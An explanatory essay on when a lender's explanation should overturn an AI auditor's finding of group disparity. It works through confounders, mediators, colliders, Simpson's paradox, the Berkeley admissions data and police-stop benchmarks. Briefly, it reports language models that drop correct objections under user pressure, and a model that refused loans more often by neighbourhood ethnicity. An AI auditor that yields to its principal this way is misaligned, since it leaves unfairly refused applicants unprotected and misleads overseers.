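# When an explanation should overturn an AI auditor's finding of disparity

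## What happens when an auditor's finding meets an explanation?

A disparity audit compares how often, or on what terms, different groups of people get a favourable decision such as a loan or a job interview. The comparison usually starts with the standard measure, demographic parity, which is the share of group A that receives a positive decision minus the share of group B that does. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure. A result well away from zero is a disparity, and it becomes a finding when the auditor reports it and states that it needs explaining. A finding does not establish that anyone discriminated, because groups can differ in ways that a lender or employer may properly take into account.

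Language models now do parts of this work. A model's principal is the organisation whose instructions it acts on, and this is often also the organisation under audit, as when a bank asks a model to check the bank's own approvals. In such cases, the first reader of the finding has a stake in it and is likely to reply with a fact meant to explain the gap. The model then has to decide whether and how to change its finding.

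### Models that audit and models under audit

Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) built *BIASINSPECTOR*, an early system of this kind. A user uploads a table of records and asks a question in plain English, such as whether a patient's type of insurance affects how medical resources are allocated. One agent (a language model that plans steps and runs software tools) cleans the data, picks suitable measures of bias and runs them. A second agent checks the plans for oversights. The agents can use 46 ready-made tools and write code for others from a library of 100 published methods. The user then gets a report that grades the bias on a five-level scale.

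The system scored 77.5% with GPT-4o on a test set that Li and colleagues designed. An agent loses a quarter of the mark for each level by which its answer misses, so 77.5% means an average miss of about 0.9 of a level. An agent that always chose the middle level would get at least 50%. GPT-4o is an old model, and the scores matter less here than the last step of the workflow, in which the system asks the user for comments, "ensuring alignment with user expectations". That aim is sensible for most software but odd for an auditor whose user would prefer a different result. Li and colleagues also graded how well the agents communicated, planned, used tools, adapted their plans and analysed results, but none of these criteria covers whether an agent keeps a correct result when the user disputes it.

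*Ablation Study of a Fairness Auditing Agentic System for Bias Mitigation* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tests a pair of agents that read the literature on colorectal cancer in younger adults and recommend which patient groups and fairness measures to check, but leave the measuring to someone else. *FairAgent* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that measures the gaps and then trains fairer models. Users can override the system's choice of which attributes count as sensitive. This is useful when they know the data better than the model does, but it also makes it very easy to remove a finding.

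In a separate line of research, the language model makes the decisions and people audit it. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) showed each of 8,373 real mortgage applications to four models twice, changing only the data about the neighbourhood. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, refused 54.7% of one set of New York applications when the file described a heavily Hispanic neighbourhood and 34.0% of the same applications when it described a mostly White one. Mistral-7B, of similar size, showed almost no gap in its decisions. Because the same applicants appear on both sides of the comparison, differences in their finances can't explain a gap, although the paired neighbourhoods could differ slightly in relative income, so the control is not quite complete. An auditor of past human decisions has no such control, because the two groups contain different people and someone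 can always point to another difference between them.

### The lending case

An invented example will serve from here on. Groups A and B have 1,000 applicants each. The lender approves 72% of A and 52% of B, a gap of 20 percentage points. At A's approval rate, 200 more people in B would have had a loan. Chance is not a serious candidate, since the sampling error on a difference like this is only about two points. A language model working for the lender reports the gap as a finding, and the lender sends back one of four replies:

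- **Products:** the applicants in B applied for riskier loan products.
- **Neighbourhood score:** a risk score for the area where each applicant lives explains the gap.
- **Officer ratings:** the lender's loan officers rated the applicants in B lower.
- **Fraud alerts:** alerts in another system, which the auditor cannot see, explain the gap.

Each reply offers a supplied factor, a variable or fact that the principal puts forward as the explanation. In a chat window, the four replies would look much the same, each a confident sentence or two from the same person, and all four could be true. They differ in how the factor relates to group membership and to the decision, and in whether the auditor can examine it.

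### Adjusting for a factor

The usual way to test such a reply is adjustment, which means comparing the groups only among people who are alike on the factor. Suppose the lender tightened its rules in July, having approved 80% of all applicants before then and 40% afterwards. Suppose too that 800 of A's applicants came in before July but only 300 of B's did. A then gets 640 early approvals and 80 late ones, which makes 72%. B gets 240 and 280, which makes 52%. The whole gap is there in the totals, and yet within each half of the year the lender approved both groups at the same rate. (Breaking a total down can even reverse the direction of a gap, an effect known as Simpson's paradox.)

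The date of application is a confounder in this example. It is associated with group membership and affects the decision, but group membership does not cause it.

A mediator is a factor through which group membership affects the decision. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the example of admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where gender may have influenced which department people applied to, and the department then influenced their chance of getting in. Adjusting for department removes that route from the comparison and leaves only the effect of gender by other routes. That effect is useful to know, but it is narrower than what the auditor set out to measure.

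A collider is a factor influenced by two others, and adjusting for it can create a link between them that did not exist. *D-separation for applied researchers* (Hartwig, Feeney and Davies, 2025) illustrates this with two fair coins. If you flip both many times and keep only the rounds with exactly one head, the second coin shows tails whenever the first shows heads, although neither coin affects the other. An auditor who examined only approved loans could be misled in the same way. If loan officers demand more of group B, approval depends on both group and finances, and approved B borrowers may look financially stronger than approved A borrowers even if the two sets of applicants were identical.

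The data alone are often not enough to determine which of these a factor is. Someone has to decide what causes what, and Hartwig and colleagues stress that every later calculation assumes this decision is correct.

*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) unintentionally shows how much the result depends on that decision. In its program, FAIRMIND, the user names the confounders and the mediators. Ordinary code then splits the gap into a direct effect, an indirect effect through the mediators, and a spurious part due to the confounders. A language model only writes the report from those numbers. In a well-known set of American census records, women were about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income. With education as the confounder and working hours as the mediator, the direct effect of gender was about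 16 of those points.

Berarducci and colleagues then ran the same dataset with relationship status and native country as confounders, and hours and occupation as mediators. The gap was now about 17 points, and the program classed 97% of it as spurious, nearly all through relationship status. They read this as no substantial discrimination. That reading is hard to accept, because relationship status is a strange confounder when its categories include "husband" and "wife", which more or less state a person's gender. But the program followed the labels its user gave it, and a principal who chose which variables to label as confounders or mediators could have obtained either report without any error in the arithmetic.

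### Four outcomes

After an explanation, a finding can be dissolved, reduced, justified or standing.

A finding is **dissolved** when no gap remains to explain. The July rule change would do this, and so would discovering that the auditor measured badly. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark that looks for disparities in AI agents' decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage, reports such an error in its own earlier draft. The draft compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two repeat runs, got a ratio of about 2.4, and treated that as a substantial disparity. But six noisy scores normally spread wider than two, by a factor of about 2.2 if the noise follows a bell curve. The ratio was close to what noise alone would produce, so withdrawing the claim was right.

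The lender seeks this outcome with its reply about products. If the groups' approval rates match among people who applied for the same product, no disparity is left to explain at the approval stage, though there may still be a question about how applicants came to those products.

A finding is **reduced** when an explanation accounts for only part of the gap. If products accounted for 8 of the 20 points, the auditor should still report the other 12. Many sincere explanations probably lead to this result, since they tend to be partly right. *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (2025) observes that a single cause rarely accounts for a disparity in every subgroup, so it looks for a set of explanations that cover different parts of the population. A lender has little reason to say its explanation is partial, so the auditor usually has to work out the remainder.

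A finding is **justified** when the gap is real but excused. The neighbourhood score belongs in this category, even if the lender claims it makes the gap disappear. The score is part of how the lender decides, and B's applicants get fewer loans because of it. If the lender treats everyone with the same score alike, comparing applicants with equal scores will show no gap, but this explains how the gap arises without removing it. To excuse the gap, the lender must also show that the score is a good enough reason to refuse people and isn't simply a proxy for group membership.

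A finding is **standing** when the explanation leaves it unchanged. The lender's reply about officer ratings may well have this result. The lender says fewer of these applicants got loans because officers rated them lower, but the officers' judgement is one of the things in doubt. Such a rating is a tainted variable, a factor that the suspected unfair treatment may itself have shaped. If officers marked B's applicants down unfairly, adjusting for the ratings would hide that unfairness from the auditor.

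The fraud alerts raise another problem. They could explain the whole disparity, but the auditor cannot compare applicants who had alerts with applicants who did not. A similar dispute arose when CNN analysed mortgage decisions at Navy Federal, an American credit union. Navy Federal objected that the analysis ignored credit scores, available cash deposits and the applicant's history with the lender. According to CU Times (2023), the public mortgage data do not contain that information, and Navy Federal declined to provide it to CNN. The public records did allow a partial check. Most of the refused applications listed a reason other than credit history, which is some evidence against credit scores as the main explanation but has little bearing on deposits.

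An auditor could avoid the difficulty by ignoring whatever the audited party says, as Biswas and colleagues do when they audit language models. They trust only the answers that auditors collect themselves. This suits their purpose because they want to know the size of a gap, which no explanation changes. But a lending auditor who followed the same rule would never hear about the change of rules in July.

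### Two ways to be wrong

When a principal explains a disparity, the auditor can mistakenly withdraw a sound finding or keep one that the explanation should have overturned. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, Chang (2026) found similar errors in language models, which dropped correct objections under pressure from a user and also rejected valid causal claims.

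Kline and Walters (2019), in *Audits as Evidence*, show how to weigh two such errors against each other. They imagine an agency that sends fictitious job applications to employers and must decide which employers to investigate. Each false accusation counts as a fixed loss, *a*, and each discriminating employer that the agency misses counts as a fixed loss, *m*. The best rule is to investigate whenever the probability of discrimination exceeds *a*/(*a* + *m*). This threshold is 50% if the two losses are equal and 75% if a false accusation is three times as bad as a miss. In one of their datasets, an employer that called back both White applicants and neither of the two Black applicants had a 62% probability of discriminating. The same evidence would therefore justify an investigation at the lower threshold but not at the higher one.

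The same reasoning applies when an auditor is given an explanation for a disparity. The explanation changes the probability that something still needs explaining, and the harm from each possible error determines how far that probability must fall before the auditor should drop the finding. A finding is only a claim that a gap needs explaining, so wrongly keeping one should do less harm than a false accusation, provided the auditor words it carefully.

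The two mistakes harm different people. If the model withdraws a sound finding, it mainly harms the applicants in B whom the lender refused without good reason, and those who apply next year. They will probably never learn that an audit took place. The lender may also suffer later if a regulator finds what its own auditor dropped. If the model keeps a finding that the lender has explained, the lender pays for needless reviews and perhaps changes a sound policy, and its loan officers work under undeserved suspicion. People at the lender may also stop reading the model's reports, which would hurt applicants the next time a gap is real.

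Of these parties, only the lender is in the conversation. If it thinks the model is unreasonably sticking to a finding, it can say so at once, give the model a poor rating, or switch to another product. People from group B aren't there to object if the model drops a finding too easily.

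## What does Simpson's paradox show about breaking a gap down?

The lender's reply about products is the easiest of the four to check, because its own records show who applied for what. Say that it offers secured loans, where the borrower pledges a car or other property that the lender can seize, and unsecured loans, where the borrower pledges nothing. Broken down by product, the figures look like this:

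| | Secured loans | Unsecured loans | All loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 640 of 800 approved (80%) | 80 of 200 approved (40%) | 720 of 1,000 approved (72%) |
| Group B | 240 of 300 approved (80%) | 280 of 700 approved (40%) | 520 of 1,000 approved (52%) |

The lender approved both groups at the same rate within each product. The 20-point gap appears only in the last column, because group A applied mostly for the product that is easier to get and group B mostly for the other one.

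### A gap that exists only in the total

This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship appears, disappears or reverses when a population is divided into parts. Let *D* be the overall gap (A's approval rate minus B's) and *d*(*z*) the gap among people who share the value *z* of some factor, such as everyone who applied for a secured loan. The paradox occurs when *D* is zero or positive while every *d*(*z*) is zero or negative, or the other way round, unless *D* and every *d*(*z*) are all zero.

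In the lending table, *D* is nonzero even though every *d*(*z*) is zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) calls this version Yule's Association Paradox and illustrates it with people who sleep in their clothes. They are more likely to wake up with a headache than people who undress, but the difference disappears among people who drank the same amount the night before.

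A group's overall approval rate is the average of its rates for each product, weighted by the group's mix of applications. For A this is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72%, and for B it is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 40% = 52%. When there are two products and the lender approves both groups at the same rate within each, the overall gap equals the difference between the products' approval rates times the difference in the groups' mix. Here that is 40 points × (0.8 − 0.3), or 20 points.

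An auditor can use this as a first check, before asking about causes. If B had filed 700 secured applications instead of 300, the mix would differ by only 0.1, and products could account for no more than 4 points of the gap. If the mix were the same in both groups, they could account for none of it.

### Berkeley, 1973

The best-known real case comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. For the autumn of 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied, and the university admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell broke the figures down by department, since the departments made the decisions. Of 85 departments, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected and six admitted significantly fewer men. When they combined the departments and adjusted for how hard each was to enter, they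 found a small but statistically significant bias in favour of women.

Textbooks usually show only the six largest departments. The 1975 paper does not print the counts for these departments, according to the notes to *Roster of applicants to six major departments at UC Berkeley*, but the statistics software R includes them.

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62% of 825 | 82% of 108 |
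| B | 63% of 560 | 68% of 25 |
| C | 37% of 325 | 34% of 593 |
| D | 33% of 417 | 35% of 375 |
| E | 28% of 191 | 24% of 393 |
| F | 6% of 373 | 7% of 341 |

According to R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley*, these six departments together admitted 1,198 of 2,691 men (44.5%) and 557 of 1,835 women (30.4%). Yet four of the six admitted women at a higher rate than men. More than half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to Departments A and B, which admitted almost two-thirds of their applicants.

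Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, calculated that if both sexes had spread their applications across the six departments in the same way, the overall admission rates would have been 39% for men and 43% for women. Nearly all of that four-point gap comes from Department A, to which only 108 women applied. The differences in the other five departments almost exactly cancel out, so these figures are weak evidence of a general preference for women.

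Bickel and colleagues concluded that the admissions committees seemed "quite fair on the whole". They attributed the gap in admission rates to women's earlier upbringing and education, which had "shunted" them towards crowded fields with less funding and poorer job prospects. They did not conclude that being a woman made no difference to the chance of getting into Berkeley.

The admissions figures could not confirm their account of the cause, because the data did not show why women chose the departments they did or how qualified the applicants were. If the women who applied to male-dominated departments were stronger candidates than the men they competed with, equal admission rates would be a sign of unfairness.

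### Two stories behind one table

The lending table leaves the same question open. Consider two accounts of how B's applicants ended up with unsecured loans.

In the first, the applicants chose freely. People who grew up in a certain farming region are used to borrowing against land or vehicles, so they ask for secured loans, and most of them happen to belong to group A. In the second, the lender's staff steered people. Applicants from both groups came in wanting much the same kind of loan, but staff told those in group B that an unsecured loan would suit them better.

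A causal graph represents such a story by drawing an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects:

- **Free choice:** group ← region → product → approval
- **Steering:** group → product → approval

In the free-choice graph, no chain of arrows leads from group to approval. The two are correlated only because region affects both. In the steering graph, group membership affects the product, which in turn affects approval, so product is a mediator.

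The table fits both graphs equally well. Under either graph, approval rates can differ between the groups overall but must match among people who applied for the same product, and the lending figures show this pattern. A million more applications would give more precise estimates of the same rates but would not show which graph is right. Every figure also matches the earlier example in which the lender tightened its rules in July, with "before July" in place of "secured".

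The auditor should still respond to the lender differently in each case. If applicants chose their products freely, the auditor should drop the finding. The finding stands if staff steered them, because B's applicants then lost 200 loans through something the lender did, and comparing people with the same product hides the steering. The auditor should then reword the finding to address how staff assign products, since the officers who approve loans treated both groups alike.

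Deciding between the stories requires facts from outside the table. A record of what each applicant first asked for would be the most useful. If 800 of B's applicants had first asked for secured loans, as many as in A, then staff moved 500 people from a product with an 80% approval rate to one with a 40% rate. B would have lost 200 approvals as a result, which accounts for the whole gap. If 550 had asked for secured loans, then staff moved 250 people and B lost 100 approvals, so the auditor should reduce the finding to 10 points. Both calculations assume that the people staff moved would have had the usual 80% chance of getting a secured loan, which would be wrong if staff moved them because they had no property to pledge.

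### Pearl's rule for choosing a comparison

In *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, Pearl (2013) argues that no statistical test can tell an auditor whether to trust the combined figures or the figures for each group, and that the choice must rest on causal assumptions. Pearl, a computer scientist, developed much of the theory of causal graphs. His paper builds on a 1981 result by the statisticians Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick, who showed that, for the same table, the combined figures can be the right ones to use in one setting and the group figures in another.

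Pearl's contribution is a rule for telling which, the back-door criterion. Suppose we want the effect of *X* on *Y*. Some paths in the graph follow the arrows from *X* to *Y*, and these carry the effect itself. Others begin with an arrow pointing into *X*. They carry association that *X* did not cause, and the analyst has to block them. Adjusting for a factor *Z* gives the right answer if *X* does not affect *Z*, directly or indirectly, and if *Z* blocks every path that begins with an arrow into *X*. The effect then comes from this formula:

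P(*Y* | do(*X*)) = Σ P(*Y* | *X*, *z*) × P(*z*), summed over all values *z*

The term "do(*X*)" means setting *X* from outside rather than observing it. P(*z*) is the share of the whole population with the value *z*, so both groups get the same weights.

In the free-choice graph, product meets both conditions. Of the 2,000 applications, 55% were for secured loans and 45% for unsecured ones. The formula gives 0.55 × 80% + 0.45 × 40% = 62% for both A and B, so group membership has no effect. In the steering graph, product fails because group membership affects it. No arrow points into group, so there is nothing to block, and the plain difference of 20 points is the effect. An auditor who applied the formula anyway would still get 62% for both groups and wrongly report no problem.

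Pearl proposes a guessing game to convince readers who don't follow the mathematics. One player programs a simulated world that produces a reversal and describes its causal structure to an analyst. The analyst uses the rule to predict whether the total or the breakdown is right, and the players check the prediction by running a randomised trial in the simulation. The rule always gives the correct prediction, but the first player has given the analyst the correct causal graph. An auditor has to find a source for that graph, and the lender may be the only party who knows how applicants came to their products.

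Pearl also shows that adjusting for more factors is no safeguard, because the gap can reverse with each one added. In a made-up example, students who smoke get higher grades than non-smokers overall, lower grades among students of the same age, and higher grades again among students of the same age and parental income. Reversals should rarely happen by chance. In simulations cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they appeared in no more than about 3% of random tables. But a lender that can try dozens of variables is not picking one at random, and it may send the auditor a variable it chose because it reversed the gap.

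Pearl argues that people find the paradox strange because they mistake statements about proportions for statements about causes. Prasanta Bandyopadhyay and colleagues object that the paradox can also arise with red and blue marbles in two bags, where nothing causes anything, and that it still surprises people. In their survey of university students, only 12% recognised that a pattern in both parts need not hold in the whole. This is a good objection to Pearl's explanation, but it does little to weaken the rule itself, because an auditor wants to know what produced the lender's decisions, which is a question about causes.

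### Does the choice of department clear the university?

Pearl's rule seems to conflict with the usual reading of the Berkeley case, because department was a mediator if gender influenced where people applied. Teaching material often misses this. For example, the lecture slides *Simpson's Paradox* call the type of program a confounding variable, which would mean that gender did not influence where people applied.

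The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the adjustment on other grounds. It argues that when we judge discrimination, the effect along one particular path often matters, rather than the effect along all of them. Its example is a Black job candidate whom earlier discrimination had denied the chance to gain qualifications. To decide whether this employer discriminated, we ask whether she would have been more likely to get the job if she had been White with the qualifications she actually has. This question is about the natural direct effect, which is the change in the outcome if group membership were different and the mediator (here, her qualifications) stayed as it was. By the same test, a woman applying to Berkeley would not, on the whole, have had a better chance as a man applying to the same department.

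That is a sound defence of the admissions committees. Whether it also clears the university depends on why women applied where they did. Perhaps the departments that were easier to enter had a reputation for treating women badly, or advertised in ways that put them off. The university may also have had some say in how many places each field could offer. If either is true, the university was responsible for part of the path from gender through department to rejection, and the direct effect leaves that part out. It is harder to hold Berkeley responsible for the schooling women had before they applied.

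So the dispute is mostly about who is responsible for the arrow from gender to department, which the graph doesn't show. The same problem arises with the lender. If people in B tend to prefer unsecured loans for their own reasons, the graph is group → product → approval, just as it would be if staff had steered them, but the applicants rather than the staff are responsible for the first arrow. An auditor therefore has to name the decision that a finding is about. Bickel and colleagues gave good reason to drop a finding about the committees, but upholding or dropping a finding about Berkeley as a whole would have required more evidence.

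### Benchmark tests of police stops

Studies of policing run into this problem regularly. A benchmark test compares how often police stop members of two groups after allowing for some factor that might properly explain a difference. Weinberger (2023), in *The Insufficiency of Statistics for Detecting Racial Discrimination by Police*, discusses an invented city from earlier work by Neil and Winship. It has 100,000 Black and 100,000 White residents, and police stop 10,000 and 5,000 of them respectively. The result depends heavily on the benchmark:

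| Benchmark | Black residents | White residents | Ratio of stop rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All residents | 100,000 | 100,000 | 2.00 |
| People who commit crimes | 15,000 | 10,000 | 1.33 |
| People who use public spaces | 40,000 | 20,000 | 1.00 |

If police stop people only in public spaces, and stop a quarter of everyone they find there, they produce all three ratios without considering race. Neil and Winship conclude that the crime benchmark is misleading here, because police treat people the same when they differ only in race.

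Weinberger objects that this still leaves out why more Black residents are in public spaces. If race is only correlated with the use of public space, the analyst should adjust for that use. But if race affected where families could get mortgages, and Black families ended up in neighbourhoods where people spend more time outside, the use of public space is a mediator. The total effect, a ratio of 2, is then the relevant figure if the decision to make stops in public spaces is itself discriminatory, while the direct effect is the better measure if the racial mix of those spaces played no part in that decision. As with Berkeley, someone has to settle what the alleged discrimination is before choosing a benchmark.

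Weinberger concludes that benchmark statistics provide no evidence for or against discrimination unless they come with assumptions about causes. On this view, a breakdown that removes a gap does not outweigh earlier evidence of discrimination, because the gap alone was never such evidence. Auditors can still report raw disparities, since they are claiming only that a gap needs explaining. But the same view implies that a gap's disappearance in a breakdown does not prove there was no discrimination.

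Weinberger also suggests who should supply the assumptions. Under a 1996 decision of the US Supreme Court, people who allege discriminatory policing must show that similar people of another race were treated differently before they can get access to official records. They can hardly do so without knowing what criteria the police used. Weinberger would let the defendant propose a causal model, and let the prosecution answer with its own model that reveals some of those criteria. If the prosecution declined, the court would accept the defendant's model when deciding whether to grant access to the records. A lending auditor could similarly tell the lender that steering remains possible until the lender shows how applicants came to their products.

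### When adjusting creates the error

Adjusting for a mediator at least measures something real, but adjusting for a collider can produce a figure that describes nothing the lender did. This is because a path that runs through a collider is blocked until the adjustment opens it.

Suppose a lender treats everyone alike. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, 50 with strong finances and 50 with weak ones. The lender approves 80% of the strong applicants and 40% of the weak, so 60 people in each group get a loan and there is no gap. A free debt-advice service signs up everyone in A through their employers, but in B only people with weak finances use it. The lender ignores who used the service.

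Someone proposes comparing only applicants who took debt advice, to make the comparison fairer. In A, all 100 applicants took advice, and the lender approved 60% of them. In B, only the 50 with weak finances took it, and the lender approved 40% of them. This comparison shows a 20-point gap even though the lender has no disparity to explain, because among people who took advice, those in B are more likely to have weak finances.

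A collider can also hide a gap. Suppose that, with the same 200 people, staff let everyone in A complete an application but turn away at the first enquiry anyone in B with weak finances. The lender then approves A's applicants at the same rates as before but approves only 60% of B's strong applicants. The approval rate among completed applications is 60% for both groups, with 60 of 100 approved in A and 30 of 50 in B.

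That comparison hides two wrongs. Staff turned away 50 people in B whose counterparts in A could apply, and the lender approved B's strong applicants at a rate 20 percentage points lower than A's. Among everyone who enquired, the lender approved 60% of A and 30% of B. But many lenders would give an auditor only the completed applications, and the auditor would then adjust for a collider without deciding to. Weinberger notes that records of police stops can mislead in the same way, because they cover only the people police chose to stop.

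## Which factors may be adjusted for, and how much can they explain?

A causal graph shows an auditor what each comparison measures. A lender's explanation can still fail for two reasons that the graph does not show: the factor may not be a good reason to refuse someone a loan, or it may be too weak to produce a gap of 20 points.

### Too few controls, or too many

An analyst who leaves out a relevant factor risks omitted-variable bias. If loan officers consider payment history, which differs between the groups but is missing from the data, the comparison can suggest discrimination where there is none. In *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019) expect this problem in most studies, because researchers can rarely measure everything that goes into a decision.

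The opposite mistake is to adjust for a factor that has no legitimate bearing on the decision. The legal scholar Ian Ayres calls this included-variable bias. An extreme example would be a test for sex discrimination that compared only men and women with equally deep voices.

Ayres's main example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case about a company that required a high-school diploma for certain promotions. Black employees were much less likely to have one, and the Court found that a diploma had little to do with how well people did the job. A regression that controlled for diplomas would have shrunk the measured racial gap and so hidden the effect the case was about.

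In *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues use a simple model of the case. Only employees with a diploma can be promoted, and their probability of promotion equals their experience, which is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups. If 70% of White employees and 30% of Black employees have diplomas, the company promotes 35% of its White employees and 15% of its Black employees. The gap averages 20 percentage points among people with the same experience, but is zero among those who also have the same diploma status.

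Both figures are correct. The zero means the company did not look at anyone's race, which matters for disparate treatment, the US legal term for treating people differently because of a protected trait. The 20 points measure the diploma rule's effect on Black employees, which matters for disparate impact, where a neutral practice harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification.

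Both biases can arise from a single variable. A postcode may give a lender real information about a loan, so that leaving it out exaggerates the gap, but it may also stand in for race, so that including it hides the gap. Ayres suggested including such variables but capping their weight in the regression at a justifiable level. Jung and colleagues point out that this level is hard to determine.

Controlling for everything can lead an auditor to underestimate discrimination. The economists Aislinn Bohren, Peter Hull and Alex Imas trace how past discrimination keeps producing unequal outcomes. Their work, as reported by Chicago Booth, indicates that traditional estimates sometimes miss more than half of all discrimination.

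### The loan officers' ratings

The lender's third reply was that its officers had rated the applicants in B lower. Suppose they rated 800 of A's applicants "good" but only 300 of B's, and the lender approved 80% of those rated good and 40% of the rest. As with the loan products, no gap then remains among people with the same rating. Unlike the diploma, the rating may well be relevant, since an experienced officer can notice things that a form leaves out. But it is also a tainted variable, so the auditor can't simply accept it.

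An auditor can check the rating itself by testing whether officers gave the same ratings to applicants from both groups who had the same income, debts and repayment record. The lender could also ask other officers to rate the files again, with names and other clues to group membership removed. If they still rated 800 of A's applicants good, but rated 500 of B's good instead of 300, then fair ratings would account for 12 of the 20 points (40 points × (0.8 − 0.5)). The auditor should then reduce the finding to the remaining 8 points.

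As at Berkeley, the right comparison depends on whose decision the finding is about. Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, studied prosecutors who decide on charges after reading police reports. The police may have discriminated both in whom they arrested and in what they wrote. An analyst can still estimate discrimination in the charging decision alone by adjusting for everything that directly influenced the prosecutors. In the paper's simulations, the estimates for that decision were accurate even when the analyst could not measure bias in the arrests.

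By the same reasoning, if a separate credit committee decides on loans after reading the officers' ratings, an audit of the committee should adjust for those ratings, but an audit of the lender should not. The lender is responsible for both the committee and the officers.

### The personal rating at Harvard

A dispute of this kind went to trial in 2018, after Students for Fair Admissions, a group that opposes racial preferences, sued Harvard for discriminating against Asian American applicants. Harvard's admissions staff gave each applicant several ratings, including a personal rating for qualities such as kindness, courage and integrity. They based the personal rating on essays, letters of recommendation and interviews. On average, Asian American applicants had higher academic ratings than White applicants but lower personal ratings.

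Peter Arcidiacono, a Duke University economist who testified for the plaintiffs, left the personal rating out of his preferred model. He argued that race had influenced the rating, because Asian American applicants still scored lower on it after he adjusted for the other information he had about them. Without the rating, his model showed that they were significantly less likely to get in than comparable White applicants.

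David Card, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified for Harvard and included the rating in his model. He argued that it summarised essays and letters that the data did not otherwise capture, so a model without it would attribute any real differences in that material to race. A gap in the ratings did not by itself show that they were biased. Card found no statistically significant penalty with the rating included. The two economists also disagreed about other choices, such as whether to analyse recruited athletes and the children of alumni with other applicants.

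Judge Allison Burroughs, who ruled for Harvard in 2019, thought it reasonable to consider the results both with and without the personal rating. Removing it from Card's model produced a small but statistically significant penalty. She accepted that some unconscious bias might have affected the ratings, but thought teachers' letters could also explain the difference, and found no intentional discrimination. An appeals court agreed in 2020. The Supreme Court ruled against Harvard in 2023 because its admissions process explicitly considered race, and left open whether the personal rating was biased.

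Card worried about omitted-variable bias and Arcidiacono about included-variable bias, and both could have been right. If the rating mixed real information with prejudice, leaving it out overstates the penalty and including it understates it. An auditor who cannot separate the information from the prejudice should report the estimates with and without the rating as a range. For the officers' ratings, that range would run from 0 to 20 points, which is far too wide to justify dropping the finding.

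### Risk-adjusted regression

Jung and colleagues propose a way to use every available variable without accepting each of them as an excuse. They call it risk-adjusted regression, and it suits decisions with a measurable aim, such as lending to people who will repay. It has three steps:

1. Estimate each person's risk. A statistical model predicts the outcome (here, default) from all the recorded information, including group membership and possible proxies. The analyst builds the model from people who got loans, since only they have a repayment record, and then applies it to everyone.
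2. Compare the groups at equal risk. A second regression predicts the lender's decision from group membership and estimated risk, and nothing else.
3. Test how much an unrecorded factor could change the answer.

The second step fits this equation:

log-odds of the decision = *θ*(group) + *g*(risk)

The curve *g* describes how the decision depends on risk, and *θ* is the difference between the groups that remains. (The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.)

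Jung and colleagues defend using group membership to predict risk, even in a test for discrimination. Their example comes from criminal justice, where women reoffend less often than men with similar records. A model that ignored sex would overstate women's risk, so the comparison at "equal risk" would be wrong.

The method addresses included-variable bias by counting a factor only as far as it predicts the outcome. If a diploma does not predict job performance, it will not change anyone's estimated risk, so it cannot explain a gap in promotions. In effect, the method uses the data to set the cap that Ayres wanted someone to choose.

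### 2.2 million police stops

Jung and colleagues tried the method on stops of pedestrians by the New York Police Department between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk (pat down the outer clothing of) someone they have stopped if they believe the person has a weapon. Frisking therefore has a clear purpose, and officers record whether they found anything.

The officers frisked 44% of the White people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. Jung and colleagues estimated the risk of carrying a weapon from frisks in 2008 and 2009, and then compared frisk rates across the roughly 1.2 million stops of the next two years. The size of the gap depended heavily on what they held constant:

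| Held constant | Odds of a frisk, relative to White people |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 1.7 |
| All recorded factors (except obvious proxies such as eye colour) | About 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | About 2 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 for Black people, 1.6 for Hispanic people |

Adjusting for everything removed most of the gap, while adjusting for risk made it larger than in the raw figures. This is partly because the White people whom officers stopped were more likely to be armed, with an average estimated risk of 2.7%, compared with 1.5% for Black people and 1.7% for Hispanic people. It is also because officers often justified a frisk with observations such as "furtive movements", which are correlated with race but predict weapons poorly. Furtive movements help explain the gap in the standard regression because officers did act on them, but they have little weight in the risk model.

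Jung and colleagues also simulated stops in which race played no direct part in the decision to frisk. The simulated officers still responded to factors that had little to do with weapons, which produced true odds ratios for being frisked of 1.6 for Black people and 1.7 for Hispanic people at equal risk. Risk-adjusted regression recovered these values almost exactly. The regression with every control showed roughly equal frisk rates, which correctly indicated no disparate treatment but badly understated the disparate impact.

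For the third step, they assumed a hidden factor that triples both the odds of a frisk and the odds that an officer finds a weapon, and allowed it to be as common or rare as they liked in each group. The disparities in the New York data remained. To check that tripling was a severe enough test, they deleted 20 of the recorded reasons for a stop from the simulated data. The range of results under the assumed hidden factor easily covered the error this caused.

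### What the method needs

Risk-adjusted regression assumes that risk is the only legitimate reason for the decision. The police might argue that frisking low-risk people in high-crime areas deters others from carrying weapons. Jung and colleagues therefore added location as a control, which lowered the ratio for Hispanic people from 1.9 to 1.6 and left the ratio for Black people at about 2.0. They acknowledge that adding such controls can reintroduce included-variable bias, and recommend it only when someone has clearly stated the reason. The same rule would be sensible for factors a lender supplies.

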